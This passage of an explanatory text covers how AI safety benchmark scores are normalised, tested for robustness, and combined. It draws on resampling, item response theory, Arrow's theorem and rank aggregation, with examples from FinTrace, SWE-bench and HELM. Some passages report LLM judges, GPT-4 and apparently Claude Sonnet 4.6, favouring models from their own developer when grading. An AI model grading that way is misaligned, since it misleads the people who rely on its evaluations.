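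The ten models nevertheless keep the same order whether they are ranked by the plain mean of the six safety indicators, by the mean of the four that concern behaviour, or by scores normalised with pool ranges. This order is more stable than the one in the May 2026 HELM table, although the evidence is weaker. Changing the constants tests only the arithmetic, because every version uses the same estimates.

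Errors in the estimates could change a model's rank. Grok 4, for example, has four flagged estimates among its six safety scores, and its composite of 0.475 puts it seventh. If all four estimates were 0.10 too high, its true composite would be 0.408 and it would come last. If they were 0.10 too low, its true composite would be 0.542 and it would come sixth, just behind Mistral Large 3. Ulurmak and Kurban do not report how their results change with the estimates, because that would need the unrounded inputs. They present the panel as an illustration and not a ranking, and recommend reporting capability, behaviour and disclosure separately.

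## Testing whether a ranking survives the choice of method

An evaluator can check how much a ranking depends on the choices behind it by changing those choices one at a time. This requires no new tests, only a record of how each model did on each test item. The evaluator should list the alternatives to try before looking at any results, because anyone who tries enough methods will probably find one that favours a particular model.

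### Five checks

The easiest checks come first.

1. Swap the normalisation: divide by targets, by fixed ranges and by pool ranges.
2. Move each target and each end of a range to the lowest and highest values that someone could reasonably defend.
3. Leave out each metric in turn.
4. Remove each model in turn, then add a few plausible ones, such as last year's versions.
5. Resample the test items and recalculate the scores.

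After each change, the evaluator records which model is ahead in every pair.

In the running example, the ranking fails the first check because dividing by targets puts the three models in the opposite order from dividing by fixed or pool ranges.

The result of the second check depends on how wide the defensible bounds are. When the evaluator divides by targets, Model C stays first for any harm target from 0.4 to 0.6, but any of the three models can come first if targets from 0.3 to 1.0 are acceptable. Changes to two targets can also combine, so with three metrics it is worth trying all eight combinations of low and high values.

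For the third check, the evaluator ranks the models on all three metrics, then again leaving out one metric at a time. Doing this under each normalisation gives twelve rankings.

| | Targets (4 rankings) | Fixed ranges (4) | Pool ranges (4) | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ahead of B | 1 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| B ahead of C | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| A ahead of C | 1 | 4 | 2, and 2 ties | 7, and 2 ties |

Without the harm score, the order is A, B, C under every normalisation. The disagreement is therefore only about how much weight the harm score should get, and more work on the refusal test would not settle it. Adding three more versions of the percentage method would change the counts, so they are not probabilities.

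The fourth check makes no difference when the constants are fixed. With pool ranges, removing Model C widens Model A's lead over Model B from 0.03 to 0.33, and adding the weak Model D puts Model A behind Model B.

To resample a test of 1,000 items, the evaluator draws 1,000 items at random, putting each one back before the next draw, so some items come up more than once and others not at all. Every model is scored on the same draw, because items that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the others. The evaluator then recalculates any pool ranges and the totals, and repeats the whole process, starting with a new draw, a few thousand times.

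Suppose each test in the example has 1,000 items, the harm grades have a standard deviation of 2, and the models' errors are independent. With fixed ranges, Model A would stay ahead of Model B in about 90% of draws. With targets, Model C would stay ahead of Model B in only about 73% of draws, because dividing by the small harm target magnifies the random error in the harm score.

### What a rank correlation can hide

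Evaluators often summarise such checks with Kendall's rank correlation, which compares two rankings of the same models pair by pair:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order)/(all pairs)

The value of τ (tau) is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. In the running example, the rankings by targets and by fixed ranges have a τ of −1.

With 13 models there are 78 pairs. If one pair changes order, Kendall's τ is (77 − 1)/78, or 0.974, whether the pair is at the top of the ranking or at the bottom. If the third model moves up to first, two pairs change order and τ is 0.949. In a ranking of 81 models, the tenth could move to first and τ would still be 0.994. A buyer who wants only the best model should therefore check whether first place changed.

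*FinTrace*, a benchmark of financial tool use, scores 13 models on nine metrics. Three of the metrics come from formulas, and a language model grades the other six from 1 to 5.

| Change | Lowest τ | What moved |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out each metric in turn | 0.974 | At most one pair |
| Give the formula metrics half the weight | 0.974 | Ranks 8 and 9 |
| Take the median of the nine metrics | 0.974 | Ranks 8 and 9 |
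| Use another model as judge | 0.949 | Ranks 2 and 3, and ranks 9 and 10 |

A τ of 0.974 here means that a single pair changed places. In two of the checks, the pair was Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, which scored 0.589 and 0.585.

None of these checks changes the normalisation. FinTrace divides the grades by 5, so the worst grade, 1, scores 0.2, whereas the worst result on a formula metric can score 0. All 13 models keep their ranks if the grades are rescaled so that a 1 scores 0, and also if all nine metrics are instead scaled by pool range. This is strong evidence that FinTrace's ranking does not depend on how the metrics are normalised.

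Changing the judge mattered more than changing the formula. The original judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was also one of the ranked models and came second. When DeepSeek V4 Pro judged instead, GPT-5.4 took second place, by 0.734 to 0.731. FinTrace reports no sign that judges favour models from their own family, on the grounds that the DeepSeek judge did not promote a DeepSeek model. That is weak evidence about the Claude judge. Claude's loss of second place under a different judge is consistent with favouritism, but a gap of 0.003 is too small to prove it.

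### Sampling luck

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) used resampling to find out how often the leader of a benchmark is really the best model. They studied 14 benchmarks of skills such as software engineering, customer service and instruction following. On 12 of them, several models shared the leading tier.

Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, which had 173 entries and 500 programming tasks. They drew 268 tasks at random, ranked all the entries, and repeated this 5,000 times. They drew fewer than 500 tasks because a full-size draw tends to preserve gaps between entries that arose by luck in the original data, while the extra noise in a smaller draw hides them. However, the smaller draw also makes the ranking look less certain where entries really do differ.

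Two entries had tied for first place with 79.2%. Each came first in only about 30% of the draws, and the next entry came first in 26%. For each entry, Xu and colleagues dropped the best tenth and the worst tenth of its ranks and kept the range in between. For both leaders, that range ran from first to sixth. They then worked down the leaderboard, adding entries to the top tier as long as all their ranges had at least one rank in common. The top tier contained 13 entries. These may still differ in quality, but 500 tasks are too few to put them in order.

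The top score on a leaderboard is also likely to be too high, because the leader is usually both good and lucky, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. Xu and colleagues estimate the excess at 0.9 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and between 0.09 and 3.86 points across the 14 benchmarks. Seven of the 13 rises in the SWE-bench Verified record in 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points. To check the correction, they ranked models on half of the tasks and scored them on the other half. The correction cut the average error in the leader's score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

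The same effect makes scores at the bottom too low. A pool range is the gap between the best and worst measured results. Chance tends to exaggerate both, so the range tends to be wider than the true spread between the models, especially when the models are close together.

Resampling does not detect a judge's bias, because the bias is present in every draw, and collecting more grades from the same judge does not remove it. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) estimated such biases on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 had graded chatbots' answers. GPT-4 favoured longer answers and models from its own developer. The rankings before and after correction had a τ of 0.80, which means that one pair of chatbots in ten changed order.

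### Metrics that measure the same thing twice

If two metrics measure the same behaviour, an average counts that behaviour twice. Suppose the evaluator adds a second harm test to the running example and all three models get the same scores on it as on the first. Harm now has half the total weight instead of a third. With pool ranges, the means become 0.5 for Model A, 0.643 for Model B and 0.5 for Model C, so Model B takes first place from Model A even though the second test added no information.

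The simplest remedy is to give each kind of behaviour a weight and split that weight among the metrics that measure the behaviour. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* extends this idea to tasks that are similar but not identical. Every task keeps some weight, similar tasks get similar weights, and adding a near-copy of a task lowers the weights of only the tasks close to it. The designer still has to choose how to measure similarity.

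Two metrics may be correlated across models only because large developers do well on both, so correlation can be a misleading measure of overlap. If one metric concerns bomb-making and the other self-harm, an evaluator may have good reason to count both in full.

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) looked for overlap among eight safety benchmarks, using answers from 192 models to more than 5,000 items. Five benchmarks test whether models refuse harmful requests. The other three test over-refusal, truthfulness, and the handling of health questions that may or may not be harmful.

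HarmBench scores correlated strongly (0.89) with scores on SORRY-Bench, another test of refusing harmful requests. Both correlated negatively (about −0.7) with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards models for answering harmless requests that look dangerous. A plain average of the eight scores therefore counts refusal several times and over-refusal once. As Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out, a model can raise such an average by refusing more requests of every kind.

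### How item response theory works

Item response theory comes from educational testing. It treats a model's answers as evidence of an underlying ability, and it allows for the fact that some items are harder or more informative than others. The version that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used gives the probability that a model passes an item as

P(pass) = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ (theta) is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty passes half the time. If its ability is one unit higher, it passes 73% of the time when a is 1 and 95% when a is 3.

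The software estimates θ, a and b together by looking for the values that best fit the table of passes and failures. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did this separately for each benchmark, so each model got eight ability estimates. They then used factor analysis on the 134 models with complete scores to look for a small number of underlying quantities, called factors, that could account for the correlations between these estimates.

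One factor explained 47% of the variation between models, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. The researchers named the three as follows.

| Factor | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark, with OR-Bench-Hard at the opposite end |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC |

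Refusal strictness was almost unrelated to truthfulness but had a correlation of 0.65 with contextual harm. The factor names are only approximate, since Do-Not-Answer tests whether a model refuses harmful requests but was grouped under truthfulness. The number of factors is also uncertain, because one of the standard tests for choosing that number supported two factors.

Item response theory has several advantages over dividing by a constant. It needs no target or worst possible value, and it can place models on the same scale even if they answered different items, which helps when results are missing. Items that every model passes drop out because they cannot separate the models. It can also shorten tests. Three sets of 25 items, less than 2% of the whole suite, ranked new models in nearly the same order on each factor as the full benchmarks did.

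The method still needs a unit. It sets the zero and the unit of each ability from the spread of the models used for fitting, so it is closer to dividing by the range of a pool of models than it looks. An evaluator can fix the scale by keeping the item values from the first fit. Even then, one unit of truthfulness and one unit of refusal strictness are comparable only as distances within a population of models, and they may not matter equally to people who use the models.

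Another difficulty is that more refusal strictness is not always better. A model at the top of that factor refuses harmful and harmless requests alike. Someone has to decide where on the scale a model should be, which cannot be determined from the data. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend reporting the abilities separately and justifying the weights in any composite.

A benchmark may mix several abilities. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* compared statistical models of the HarmBench results by how well they predicted answers left out of the fitting. A model with three abilities predicted these answers clearly better than a model with one. The three abilities corresponded to direct requests, requests set in a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The copyright items, a quarter of the total, were the least related to the rest, probably because reproducing a text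 depends on whether the language model has memorised it. Without these items, a model with two abilities predicted only slightly better than a model with one.

### Combining ranks instead of scores

An evaluator can avoid units by using only the order of the models on each metric. A model's win rate on a metric is the share of the other models it beats, and its mean win rate is the average over all metrics. A Borda count gives the last model on each metric no points, the second-to-last model one point and so on, and then adds up the points. If there are no ties, the two methods rank the models identically.

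In the running example, Model A gets 2 points for refusal, 2 for accuracy and 0 for harm, a total of 4. Model B gets 3 and Model C gets 2. Changing the harm scale to run from 1 to 11 or from 0 to 1,000 does not change these totals, and neither does unequal spacing between the harm grades.

However, this method ignores the size of each difference. Model A would still have 4 points and rank first if its harm score were 9.0 instead of 0.9. On a saturated metric, a lead of one prompt in 500 counts as much as a lead of 200 prompts would.

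Ranks also depend on which models are in the comparison. Suppose we add two models to the example, both worse than all the others on refusal and accuracy, with harm scores between those of Models A and B. Model B beats both new models on all three metrics, but Model A loses to them on harm, so Model B then leads by 9 points to 8.

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found the same effect in HELM's results on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. For the world history questions, they averaged the ranks of 15 models on accuracy, speed and length of output. Claude 3 Opus was third and GPT-3.5 fifth. Adding Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15, moved GPT-3.5 up to fourth and Claude down to fifth. They found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

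Majority voting across metrics avoids this problem because it compares models two at a time, so no third model can affect the result. But the results can be circular. On the formal logic questions, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4, each by two metrics to one.

### Arrow's theorem and the replies to it

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that every method of this kind has some such fault. Suppose there are at least two metrics and three models, and a rule must turn any possible set of rankings by metric into one complete and consistent ranking. No rule can meet all of these conditions:

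- If every metric puts one model above another, the combined ranking does too.
- The combined order of two models depends only on how each metric orders those two.
- No single metric always decides the order.

Mean win rate breaks the second condition. Majority voting meets all three but can produce a circle instead of a ranking. Priority ordering breaks the third, because the most important metric decides every comparison in which the models differ on it. A weighted sum of scores with fixed constants avoids all these faults, but only because it uses the sizes of the differences as well as their order, which requires exchange rates between the metrics.

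In 2024, Zhang and Hardt applied the theorem to benchmarks with many tasks and described a trade-off between diversity and stability. The more differently the tasks rank the models, the more easily an irrelevant change, such as adding a weak model, can alter the overall ranking. This is a problem for safety composites, which usually include several metrics because those metrics measure different things.

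*Beyond Arrow* replies that real metrics do not produce every possible set of rankings. For example, it may be possible to arrange the models in a line so that each metric ranks one model first and the others lower the further they are from it on either side. If so, and the number of metrics is odd, majority voting always gives a consistent ranking. Models A, B and C meet this condition when arranged in that order, because refusal and accuracy favour one end and harm favours the other.

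Gordienko and colleagues tested how often the condition holds in the MMLU results, mostly with small sets of models. It held in almost every case with three measures of accuracy, but in 40% of cases with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency, although majority voting still gave a consistent ranking in 81% of those cases. The reply therefore works best when the metrics nearly agree, but the choice of method also matters least then.

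If there is no consistent ranking, the evaluator can look for a model that beats every other model. If there isn't one, the evaluator can publish a shortlist, which is the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. Of 80 datasets from another collection, 40 gave a consistent ranking, 21 more had a model that beat all the others, and 18 of the remaining 19 gave a shortlist.

*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) measures how easily different methods of combining scores can be manipulated, by counting how many of a benchmark's tasks a developer would have to train a model on for it to rank first. For 4,507 models and 24 reasoning tasks, the median was 13 tasks under a plain mean and 22 under mean win rate. A plain mean is easier to manipulate because a jump from 20% to 100% on one task can make up for small deficits on many others.

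The comparison assumes that training on a task brings a perfect score and doesn't lower scores on other tasks, which makes cheating look easier than it is. It also leaves out the possibility that a developer submits extra models that take wins from a rival, as the two newcomers did to Model A. Mean win rate is especially vulnerable to this. Stanford's researchers switched from mean win rate to mean scores for a newer HELM leaderboard in 2025, partly because win rates depended on which models were compared.

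### Publishing no composite

If the checks show that the order depends on the method, the evaluator can publish the results in a table without combining them. The table should give each metric in its own unit, with its standard error and any pass mark. The table for the running example would look like this, under the same assumptions about test size as before.

| | Refusal (pass mark 92%) | Accuracy (pass mark 75%) | Mean harm score (at most 0.8) | Result |
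|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 97.0 ± 0.5 | 78.0 ± 1.3 | 0.90 ± 0.06 | Fails on harm |
| Model B | 94.0 ± 0.8 | 76.0 ± 1.4 | 0.70 ± 0.06 | Passes |
| Model C | 90.0 ± 0.9 | 72.0 ± 1.4 | 0.60 ± 0.06 | Fails on refusal and accuracy |

Only Model B passes. The pass marks need justification, because Model A would also pass with a harm limit of 1.0. Model B's accuracy is less than one standard error above the pass mark, so if its true accuracy is 76%, it would fail about one in four repeats of the test.

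The table can also mark the undominated models, those that no other model matches or beats on every metric. Being undominated is a poor guide to quality by itself. Five of FinTrace's 13 models are undominated, and they rank first (Claude Opus 4.6), third (GPT-5.4), eleventh, twelfth and last. The last-placed model, Qwen 3.5 9B, has perfect scores for efficiency and for avoiding repeated calls because it hardly used its tools. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranks second but is dominated, because Opus matches or beats it on all nine metrics. A pass mark of 0.6 for choosing the right tools would remove the three low-ranked models.

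Such a list narrows the choice less as the number of metrics grows, because almost every model is then best at something. Pass marks, like targets, give no credit for doing better than required.

There is still a case for publishing a single number next to the table. A buyer comparing fifty models on twenty metrics will combine the metrics somehow, perhaps by averaging the columns as they stand or by looking only at the most familiar one. Journalists and competitors may do the same and publish the result. An official composite with stated constants and exchange rates is easier to criticise than a private impression, and anyone who disagrees with the weights can recalculate it from the table. A single number also makes it easier to see whether a developer's models are improving from year to year, provided the tests, the judge and the constants stay the same.
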